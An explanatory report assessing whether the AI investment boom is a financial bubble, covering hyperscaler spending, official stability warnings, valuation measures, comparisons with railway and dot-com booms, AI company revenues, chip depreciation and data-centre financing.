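# Is the AI investment boom a bubble that threatens financial stability?

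## The boom, the official warnings and the comparison with earlier bubbles

The AI investment boom is the surge in spending on data centres, chips and power equipment that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta, which are known as hyperscalers because they run computing at the largest scale. Share prices have risen along with the spending because investors expect AI to earn large profits. The companies increasingly borrow to keep building. Central banks and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have warned about the boom since late 2025.

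Those warnings, and most of the commentary on them, treat two separate questions as one: whether AI assets cost more than their likely earnings justify, and whether a fall in their price would hurt not only their owners but also banks, credit markets or the wider economy. Even if the assets are overpriced, a fall in their price might not do wider damage.

### The scale of the spending

The usual measure of the boom is capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. For 2026 Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total at $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in the companies' first forecasts in January. In the third quarter the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year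 earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, estimates that the year's total will be nearly three times the 2024 level. Adding SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, at its upper figure of $88 billion brings the total to $828 billion, the figure Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Several banks expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

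These totals are a rough guide to AI spending. They include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leave out Oracle, the Chinese companies and the smaller firms that rent out computing power. The forecast fell slightly between July and October because Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered capacity late, not because companies had become more cautious.

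### What would make it a bubble

A bubble exists when assets cost much more than a reasonable forecast of their future earnings supports. It can last for years without prices falling, and a fall doesn't prove there was a bubble, because bad news also lowers the price of fairly valued shares. A share index is in a correction when it has dropped at least 10% from its recent peak, and in a bear market when it has dropped 20%, whether or not shares were overpriced.

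The difficulty lies in "reasonable forecast", because share prices react violently to small changes in the forecast. Take the simplest textbook case, a company that pays out all its earnings to shareholders. If next year's earnings are *E*, earnings grow at a steady rate *g* for ever, and investors want a yearly return of *r*, the fair price is

*P* = *E* / (*r* − *g*)

With *r* at 8% and *g* at 4%, the shares are worth 25 times next year's earnings. If expected growth falls to 3%, they are worth 20 times. That 20% fall would count as a bear market, even without a bankruptcy, fraud or a drop in current profits. Raising *r* to 9% with *g* still at 4% has the same effect, which is one reason officials who worry about AI shares also worry about government bond yields.

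Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep lending, making payments and absorbing losses under stress. Whether a fall in prices threatens it depends mostly on who holds the asset and whether they borrowed to buy it. A saver who owns $100 of shares outright loses $50 if their price halves, and may spend less as a result, but has no lenders to repay. If a bank holds $100 of mortgage securities, funded with $3 of its own money and $97 of borrowed money, a 4% fall leaves it with $96 of assets and $97 of debt. Its lenders have reason to withdraw their money before they know whether the loss is real. The bank then sells whatever it can, which pushes prices down for everyone else who holds the same securities.

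The last two big American crashes were close to these two extremes. The Nasdaq index, which included most listed internet companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Shareholders bore most of that loss. The recession of 2001 was short and mild, and no large American bank failed. In the 2008 crisis, losses began in one part of the mortgage market but fell on heavily indebted institutions, and lending contracted sharply across the world. Lehman Brothers, for example, had borrowed roughly $30 for every dollar of its own.

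### What the officials measured in October 2025

The first prominent warnings came within two weeks of each other. On 2 October 2025 the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for threats to the financial system, concluded that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 2 October 2025* (2025) cites two measures that members had considered. American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the dot-com bubble on the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio, which divides share prices by average earnings over the past ten years. The ratio of share prices to the earnings that analysts expected over the coming year was 25 for the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. That was high but below dot-com levels.

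The two measures disagree because they use different profits. The ten-year average includes earlier years when profits were lower, so it makes any company with fast-growing profits look expensive. The forward ratio uses analysts' forecasts, so it makes a company look cheap when those forecasts are too optimistic. Choosing between the measures requires deciding whether to believe the forecasts, so neither measure can settle that question.

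The Committee was more specific about what could trigger a fall. AI might improve or spread more slowly than investors hoped, or competition might reduce profits. Shortages of power, data or materials might slow construction. A conceptual breakthrough might also let developers build powerful models with far less infrastructure, which would help AI progress but badly hurt the companies that sell the infrastructure. Members also noted that the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, more than at any time in the past 50 years, so a fall in AI shares would almost directly affect anyone who owned an index fund.

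The Committee wrote that valuations "appear stretched", but it saw upside as well as downside risks and gave no probability or date for a fall. It judged that British banks could keep supporting households and businesses even if conditions were much worse than expected, and it left unchanged the extra capital buffer that it can order banks to build up when risks grow. Because that buffer covers losses on British lending, the decision was only weak evidence that the Committee was calm about American technology shares.

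That month the IMF (2025) also estimated what American shares ought to cost. The forward price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 stood at about the 96th percentile of its range since 1990. IMF staff thought a simple historical ranking was unfair because the economy has changed, so they built a model that links share prices to proxies for earnings growth and for the extra return investors demand for taking risk. They ran it thousands of times on random samples from the preceding five years. The resulting fair ratio was at about the 81st percentile, which is high by historical standards but lower than the actual ratio. Staff put the overvaluation at about 10 percentage points and noted that it had been larger in the dot-com years.

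The estimate suggests an expensive market rather than a bubble, since 10% above fair value is hardly "much more". But it is not fully reliable, because the model uses earnings growth as an input and its benchmark for normal prices comes from five years in which technology shares mostly soared. If investors are wrong about how much AI will earn, a model of this kind is poorly suited to detecting the error.

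IMF staff worried more about concentration, which was higher than in the dot-com bubble. The "Magnificent 7" (the four hyperscalers plus Apple, Nvidia and Tesla) made up 33% of the index. Staff said share prices could fall if these companies failed to earn the returns that investors expected, and outlined how that fall could lead to a credit squeeze. When prices drop, investors who have borrowed to buy shares must sell to meet demands for more collateral, which pushes down the prices of other assets too. Borrowers' net worth shrinks, lenders reach their risk limits, and firms with no connection to AI find it harder to get a loan. Shareholders' losses can therefore threaten financial stability if there is enough borrowing.

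### How the warnings changed in 2026

In April 2026 the IMF considered the chance that war in the Middle East would slow AI investment, and judged that the effect on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October it named an AI-driven correction as one of three main risks, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) emphasized borrowing and circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Trouble at one such customer would lower the supplier's expected revenue and make the deal's debt riskier. They also reported that in the IMF's stress test, which models a severe general downturn, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up below their regulatory capital minimums, up from 18% a year earlier.

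The IMF had become, if anything, a little calmer about share prices. It found that the profits of the core AI companies had eased the pressure on valuations, according to *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), an account of the full assessment by the Chinese financial site 金融界. 耿 and 刘 (2026), in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the IMF held that none of the three risks need threaten stability by itself, but that they could if weaknesses in the financial system amplified them until credit dried up.

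Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, was still talking about prices on 1 October 2026, when he told the BBC that there could be "some correction of asset prices at some point" (summarised in Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). He said AI companies were all "currently priced to be a winner", and recalled Netscape, which led the early internet and no longer exists. This is a good argument that some AI shares are overpriced, but a weaker one that the whole group is, because the eventual winner might be worth enough to make up for the losers.

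The November reports are mostly about financing. The European Central Bank's (ECB) *Financial Stability Review* (2026) has the bluntest official sentence on prices, which says that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", but it also says that AI companies were adding debt and that circular financing made real demand hard to gauge. The ECB judged that euro area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, though they could suffer through their links to hedge funds, insurers and other non-bank financial firms. It also compared the boom with the dot-com bubble. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) highlights one of the signs the ECB cited, a wave of very large share listings, which can mark the last stage of a boom.

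The Bank of England published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) eight days later. The Committee, which had concentrated on price ratios a year earlier, now described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It said this was tying the global financial system more closely together, making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It also said that little stress had spread so far. It reported that investors' hopes for AI earnings had risen and fallen and some market moves had been excessive, but the British financial system had held up.

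The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, published its own report on 13 November. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Fed found that the forward price-to-earnings ratio had fallen over the past year because expected earnings had risen faster than prices, but that it remained above its historical median. The lower ratio is reassuring only if those earnings forecasts are reliable, and the ECB calls them very ambitious.

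For each report the Fed also asks contacts in finance and universities what worries them. This time 87% named AI, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), and AI was among the risks whose mentions had grown most since the spring. The contacts meant several things by "AI", including AI-assisted cyberattacks, complicated financing and a fall in share prices, so people are wrong to quote the figure as if 87% of experts expected a crash. It shows that concern about AI is widespread, but it is little evidence of how many contacts think the shares are overpriced.

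### Powell's reply: these companies have earnings

At the end of October 2025, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, made the best-known official argument against the dot-com comparison. He said that many dot-com firms had been "ideas rather than companies", whereas today's highly valued firms "actually have earnings" (Fortune, 2025).

Powell was right about that. Microsoft earned nearly $134 billion in its latest financial year. Unlike Pets.com, a company with that income can write off a bad investment and keep operating.

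But investors can still pay far too much for shares in a profitable company. Cisco, which made the equipment that directs internet traffic, was profitable in 2000 and was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its shares then lost nearly 90% of their value and took about 25 years to return to their old peak, even though the company never came close to failing.

Powell's point also doesn't cover who has lent to whom, and the facts on this have changed since he made it. Earnings differ from cash because a company that buys a chip pays at once but spreads the cost in its reported profit over the years it expects to use the chip. Quiroz-Gutierrez found that in the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in; only Microsoft did not. Powell also thought data-centre spending was not especially sensitive to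 interest rates, which is easier to believe of companies that spend their own cash than of companies that borrow.

The Fed's current leaders have mostly talked about things other than a possible AI bubble. Kevin Warsh, the chair, argued before taking the job that AI would raise productivity and hold down inflation, which could be true whether or not AI shares are overpriced. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, gave a speech on AI and finance on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters, he focused on trading algorithms that act alike, cyberattacks, and AI agents that could speed up a bank run by moving customers' deposits within moments. These risks come from using AI in finance and would exist even if AI shares were fairly priced.

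### Railways, fibre and dot-coms

People who compare AI with past booms usually reach for one of three, and the three ended differently.

In Britain in the 1840s, Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of new railway in three years. Investors could buy shares with a small deposit, but they had to pay the rest whenever the company called for it. Many had to sell other assets to do so, and this drain on cash worsened the financial crisis of 1847, although bad harvests and failed bets on grain also contributed heavily. Railway shares lost more than half their value by 1850. The American railway boom after the Civil War involved the same technology, but it relied much more on debt, a major bank was more closely tied to that debt, and it ended worse. Jay Cooke & Company, one of the country's leading banks, had committed itself to the Northern Pacific Railway and could not sell the railway's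 bonds. The bank closed in September 1873, the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days, and a long depression followed.

The telecom boom of the late 1990s was financed differently from the dot-com boom, although the two overlapped and people often treat them as one event. Dot-com companies sold shares, so shareholders bore the losses, whereas telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. They did so partly because of a claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers the money to buy their equipment, an early form of circular financing. When traffic fell short of expectations, WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, and bondholders and banks took significant losses. The banking system survived because those losses were widely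 spread and small enough to absorb.

The Fed compares the AI boom with the telecom build-out of the 1990s. According to 樊's summary, it found that data-centre investment may soon outpace that build-out. The important difference it noted was that strong cash flow had let the hyperscalers invest on this scale with less borrowing, at least until this year. That difference still matters a good deal, because WorldCom had no search engine or cloud business to fall back on. But the qualification "until this year" implies that the difference is shrinking.

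A more cheerful reading of this history is sometimes called the productive-bubble argument. The economist Carlota Perez has long argued that financial manias fund the infrastructure on which later prosperity rests, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said much the same about AI in October 2025. On this view, society keeps useful infrastructure, such as railways, even though the investors who funded it lose their money. This is roughly what happened with fibre. Most of the new cable lay unused in 2002, but new owners bought it for a fraction of its cost, and it later carried cheap broadband and video.

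The argument that a crash leaves useful infrastructure behind is weaker for AI. Trains still run on routes from the 1840s, and buried fibre lasts for decades, but most of the cost of an AI data centre goes on chips and the machines around them, which last years rather than decades. Unused fibre was still useful when demand caught up, whereas a chip left idle for five years is close to scrap. The buildings, the power connections and whatever people have learned by training the models would outlast a crash, but they would account for a smaller share of the money spent than what the railway and fibre investors left behind. On the other hand, Microsoft's late deliveries suggest that at least one large buyer is short of computing capacity now, a shortage the telecom companies never faced.

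Even where an investment boom benefits society in the long run, lenders need to be repaid on a fixed date. The Northern Pacific railroad finished its line across the country in 1883, ten years after its bonds had brought down Jay Cooke's bank.

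## Whether AI earnings can justify the spending and the share prices

### How much revenue the equipment needs

The best-known attempt to check the spending against revenue is *AI's $600B Question*, written in June 2024 by David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn started with Nvidia's chip sales, then running at about $150 billion a year. He doubled that to $300 billion because chips make up only about half the cost of a data centre, with the rest going on energy, buildings and backup generators. He then doubled it again, to $600 billion in annual revenue, to give whoever uses the chips a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half of what customers pay is left after the cost of the computing.

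Nvidia's latest quarter gives a much larger answer. In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres:

$115.8 billion × 0.93 × 4 quarters ≈ $431 billion of chips a year

$431 billion × 2 × 2 ≈ $1.7 trillion

Three months earlier, Nvidia (2026) had reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue, which gives $1.4 trillion by the same method. Cahn's own update that July, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026), gave $1.5 trillion. Doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026 gave the same figure.

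The $1.7 trillion is the revenue that one year's equipment purchases must generate over their working life. If the equipment lasts five years, that is about $345 billion a year. If companies kept buying at today's rate for five years, they would have five years' worth of equipment running at once and would then need $1.7 trillion every year.

Some of the assumptions are out of date. Counting only Nvidia's chips leaves out those that Google and others design for themselves, and memory has become far more expensive, so Cahn expects the chip-based estimate to be increasingly too low. On the other hand, the test omits benefits that companies don't record as AI revenue, such as Meta's better-targeted advertising. The 50% margin is also a guess. At 25%, the required revenue falls to about $1.15 trillion, but the lower margin would hurt investors who bought the shares expecting a high one.

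The consulting firm Bain used a different method in *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (September 2025). Bain estimated that meeting demand for computing by 2030 would take about $500 billion of capital spending a year. It concluded that this would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, based on the share of revenue that cloud companies can sustainably spend on equipment. Even if companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and put the savings they expect from AI into data centres, the total would fall $800 billion short of the required revenue.

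Bain assumes that each dollar of capital spending requires four dollars of revenue, while Cahn assumes two. Bain's ratio is higher mostly because a cloud company's revenue also has to cover staff, research and sales. The four hyperscalers will spend over $700 billion this year, which would require nearly $3 trillion of revenue at Bain's ratio. That ratio comes from an established business, though, and a fast-growing one can reasonably spend ahead of its revenue for some years. J.P. Morgan estimates that a 10% return would require much less, $650 billion of new annual revenue, according to anomalyinvestments in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*. These estimates differ too much to give a reliable figure for the shortfall.

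Estimates of the revenue needed are all still well above what AI earns now. The venture investor Tunguz estimates that AI earns $100–200 billion a year and would need to earn $1.2–1.5 trillion in 2030, so revenue would have to grow about 55% a year for five years. Google's cloud business is growing faster than that, at 82%, but Microsoft's (43%) and Amazon's (37%) are growing more slowly. All three rates include ordinary cloud services as well as AI. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) used a stricter count and found only $63–73 billion of business revenue that filings and executives' disclosures could support as of May, though Dubach treats that figure as a minimum.

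Goldman Sachs projects that yearly AI spending will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion. Its analysts based these figures on forecasts of Nvidia's sales and say they did not forecast how many people would use AI, so the projection is not evidence of demand from users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

In 2024 OpenAI took in most of the industry's revenue, about $3.4 billion a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, overtook it in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the new, unaudited accounts. OpenAI is still private, and its figures reached the press through investors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI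 revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Compared with a year earlier | about 12 times | almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

The table makes Anthropic's sales look slightly larger relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. The adjusted figures also leave out real costs. OpenAI's adjusted loss of $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which adds that an operating loss is not the same as a cash outflow.

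Anthropic's headline losses are even less useful as a guide to its cash. It lost $104 billion in nine months, but Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of that to an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of the notes, and Anthropic recorded that increase as a loss. Its operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls the company profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

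Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found that lower prices and contract discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

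OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. It told investors that its revenue was running at roughly $50 billion a year by the end of September. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this was $20 billion less than the figure OpenAI had given them a month before.

Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion over about two decades, nearly all of it on computing. About $70 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate ($68 billion). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, which is enough to pay next year's bill, but it will need to grow to make the later payments.

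Anthropic's share price depends on growth too. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). For that to be 25 times next year's earnings, Anthropic would have to earn $60 billion next year. At a 25% profit margin, that would take $240 billion of revenue, three and a half times the present rate. Anthropic would reach that level in under a year at the third quarter's growth rate, or in about three years if growth slowed to 50% a year. Investors can sensibly pay a higher multiple for a company growing that fast, but they would then be relying even more on the growth forecast.

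### How long the chips last

All these profit figures depend on depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years it is expected to last. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers. It deducts $16.7 billion from profit each year if it expects them to last six years, or $33.3 billion if it expects three. The estimate doesn't change how much cash the company has spent. But if it chose six years and the servers turn out to be worthless after three, it must write off the remaining $50 billion at once.

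Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks the hyperscalers depreciate their chips over too many years, because Nvidia releases new ones every two or three years. In November 2025 he estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 this would inflate Oracle's profits by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%. Cahn had argued in 2024 that each better generation of chips would lower the value of the last one faster than the market expected.

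Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. Colette Kress, its finance chief, said the same month that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation.

Rental prices are better evidence of a chip's useful life than either Burry's product cycle or how heavily old chips are used. A new chip doesn't make an old one useless, but an old chip can run day and night at a rent too low to recover its cost. An hour on an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, rented for as much as $8 that year and around $2 by late 2025, which supports Burry.

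The 2026 evidence supports Nvidia. Anthropic told investors that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. In a glut, owners of idle chips would offer short rentals at a discount. Depreciating chips over six years therefore looks defensible while the shortage lasts. If supply overtakes demand, old chips will lose value and revenue from new ones will disappoint, so the hyperscalers could face large write-offs and weaker sales in the same year.

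The companies don't agree on the useful life of their servers. In January 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was advancing quickly. The same month Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

Burry's figure of $176 billion over three years is about $59 billion a year across several companies, and Microsoft alone earned more than twice that in its latest financial year. If he is right, the shares are more expensive relative to earnings than they look, but the correction would not wipe out the profits. However, Burry used spending plans from late 2025, and the same method would give a larger figure today.

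### What business customers get for their money

The claim that 95% of company AI pilots fail is the most quoted evidence that AI doesn't pay. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They counted a tool as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

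The 95% figure refers to tools built for a particular business task. Of the organisations studied, 60% had looked into such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into use. So about one in four pilots succeeded, and most of the "failures" never ran one. More organisations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots. The sample was small and not random, the results relied largely on people's recollections, and the study period was too short to capture slow projects. The study is decent evidence that companies in early 2025 struggled to fit AI into their work, but it cannot show that AI lacks value.

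In February 2026, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues published a much better survey, *Firm Data on AI*, which questioned almost 6,000 executives at representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% said it had not affected their productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

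Customers have spent far more since then. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and more than 1,900 of them had spent over $1 million in twelve months. Few companies would spend that much on a tool they found useless, but spending is only an indirect sign of returns. Anthropic's customers are also self-selected, and a large share are software developers. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, so the typical firm may have changed much less since February.

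### Whether the demand is real

Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist who is the best-known critic of the industry's finances, argues that generative AI is a bad business however many people use it. An extra user costs an ordinary software company almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model uses computing power, so heavy users on a flat subscription can cost more than they pay. A related blog post, *Portents Of Doom* (dshr, 2026), argues that AI companies inflated demand with subsidies they could no longer afford.

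OpenAI's accounts fit this description fairly well. Anthropic's count against it, because a company with an adjusted margin of 15% is not selling everything at a loss. Demand also kept growing after dshr's post in July. But both companies cut prices in that period, so nobody has yet tested how much customers would buy at higher prices.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, takes the opposite view. He said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Constellation Research, *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*), and Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since doubled from $57 billion. Huang was right about demand for chips, but Nvidia's sales are the hyperscalers' spending, some of which suppliers finance, so they can't be evidence that the spending is profitable.

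The hyperscalers' chief executives have mostly argued that building too little would be worse than building too much. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet said in 2024 that the risk of under-investing was dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late would be worse. Each may be right about his own company, but if every rival reasons the same way, together they will build more than the market can support and their shareholders will lose money.

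In China, officials and executives have complained of data centres that already stand idle. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said in March 2025 that he saw the start of a bubble in which developers were building without customers in mind. That July Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to invest in AI and computing power, and Reuters reported that the government was planning a network to sell surplus capacity. In February 2026 Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of the chipmaker SMIC, said companies wanted to build ten years' worth of data centres in one or two, without fully working out what the data centres would do. Much of the idle Chinese capacity was in remote places or used unsuitable chips, so it is stronger evidence of careless building than of weak demand for AI. American companies could make the same mistake, but the shortage of computing power suggests they have not done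 so on a large scale so far.

### Whether the technology will stall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that AI investment is based on a technical mistake. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning, the method behind today's models, was "hitting a wall", and he has since argued that making models larger would not make them reliable. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would still fail at least three of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027. One of the tasks was to convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

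Marcus's prediction that progress would stall has not come true. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version of the proof in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, followed the next day. Marcus has a stronger case on reliability. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4%, so guessing looks more like a fault of particular products than a limit of the technology.

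Marcus also predicted that AI models would earn little or no profit in 2025, and this was true of OpenAI and Anthropic. The reason may be price competition more than technical limits. Cahn argued in 2024 that computing was becoming a commodity sold by the hour, and that companies with high fixed costs and many rivals usually cut prices until little profit is left. Better models don't prevent this if competitors have them too, so investors could lose money even though Marcus was wrong that progress would hit a wall.

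### Whether the price and the timing are right

Many of AI's strongest believers also think some investors have overpaid. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited, and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. Both claims can be true, as in 1999, when investors were right that the internet was important but still paid too much for internet shares.

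Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried more about timing. In December 2025 he said that an AI company must order data centres a year or two before it knows what it will earn. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. That month Fortune (2026) quoted him as preferring "the largest revenue" to "the largest data center". Less than a year later, Anthropic had commitments of nearly $900 billion. Its revenue had grown about twelvefold over the year to September, so the commitments are not obviously reckless, but they leave less room for the error he described.

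Some bank chiefs have predicted when share prices might fall. In October 2025 Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase said he was far more worried than others about a serious correction within six months to two years, although he expected AI as a whole to pay off. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs expected a drop within one or two years. On 19 November 2026 American share indexes hit seven-month lows, although Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The fall came within the periods both men gave, but markets fall so often that predicting a drop within two years is not very informative.

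Peter Oppenheimer, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, argued that same October that AI shares were not yet in a bubble because profits had driven most of the rise and the leading companies had strong balance sheets. The profit argument is essentially Powell's and still has force, but the balance sheets have weakened since. Investors have noticed, and distinguish between companies accordingly, which people don't usually do in a mania. In July 2026, ARPU observed, they responded more favorably to Microsoft than to Alphabet because Microsoft still had cash left over after its capital spending.

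However, some of the claims behind the share prices are hard to call reasonable forecasts. dshr notes that SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June, put its total potential market at $28.5 trillion, when the whole American economy produces about $32 trillion a year. Companies routinely exaggerate this figure, and it is not a prediction of sales. But the listing valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, and a buyer at that price had to believe the company would win at least a modest share of that market.

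## How the data centres are paid for

The large technology companies used to pay for most of their investment out of their own profits. If demand for a data centre funded this way disappoints, shareholders bear the loss and there is no lender to repay. By the third quarter of 2026, most of these companies were spending more than their own cash could cover, so they turned to outside money.

### Bonds

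A company that sells a bond owes the money whether or not the data centre earns anything, so its shareholders still take the first loss. Bondholders lose only if the whole company gets into financial trouble, or if they have to sell after the bond's price has fallen. Hyperscalers sold more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly for terms of over five years, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The Bank of England expects them to sell more than $305 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

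Investors have been keen to lend. Meta offered $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and received orders for $125 billion, according to IESE Insight, a business-school magazine. Its 30-year bond paid only 0.98 percentage points more than American government debt. In February 2026 Alphabet sold a 100-year bond.

Official estimates of this borrowing's share of the bond market differ widely. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers at about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The Fed's figure is about 31%, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). The Fed also counts chipmakers, data-centre operators and other borrowers in advanced computing, and it compares them only with non-financial companies.

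The Bank's market is also larger. If $305 billion is 8% of it, it is worth about $3.8 trillion a year. The Fed found about $680 billion of new computing debt of every grade by October, so its market can't be much larger than $2.2 trillion. The difference is probably that the Bank's market includes banks, which issue a great many bonds. The Fed's 31% is the more useful measure of how far ordinary companies' borrowing now depends on AI.

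All this new debt has made borrowing more expensive for the hyperscalers themselves. Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, wrote in a letter to two members of the European Parliament that the effects on other companies had been small and temporary, and that there had been no significant effect on governments. The Bank of England, however, thinks AI financing may be pushing up real interest rates worldwide.

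### Leases, and the Hyperion project

When a hyperscaler leases a data centre, another company does the borrowing. A developer builds the data centre, the hyperscaler promises to rent it for years, and the developer borrows against that promise from banks, bond investors or private credit funds (investment funds that make loans). If demand falls, the hyperscaler still owes rent until the lease ends. After that, the developer has an empty building and a loan to repay, and its lenders bear any losses that the developer's own money doesn't cover.

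A hyperscaler is bound to pay rent from the day it signs a lease, but American accounting rules keep the lease off its balance sheet until the building goes into use. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *How to Read an AI Headline* that Microsoft alone had $329.1 billion of leases that had yet to start.

Some projects also use a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one asset and borrows against it. Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, is the best-known example. In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture, keeping 20% and giving the other 80% to funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specialises in private credit. A vehicle on Blue Owl's side sold the project's bonds, which were rated A+ and yielded 6.58% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

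The vehicle owes the bondholders and pays them out of Meta's rent. Meta doesn't report the venture's debt as its own because it owns only a fifth of the venture and, on its reading of the rules, doesn't control the decisions that matter most to the venture's results. The lease will appear on Meta's balance sheet once the buildings open. But the lease initially runs for only four years, with options to renew, so Meta can record much less than the rent it would pay if it kept renewing until the bonds mature in 2049.

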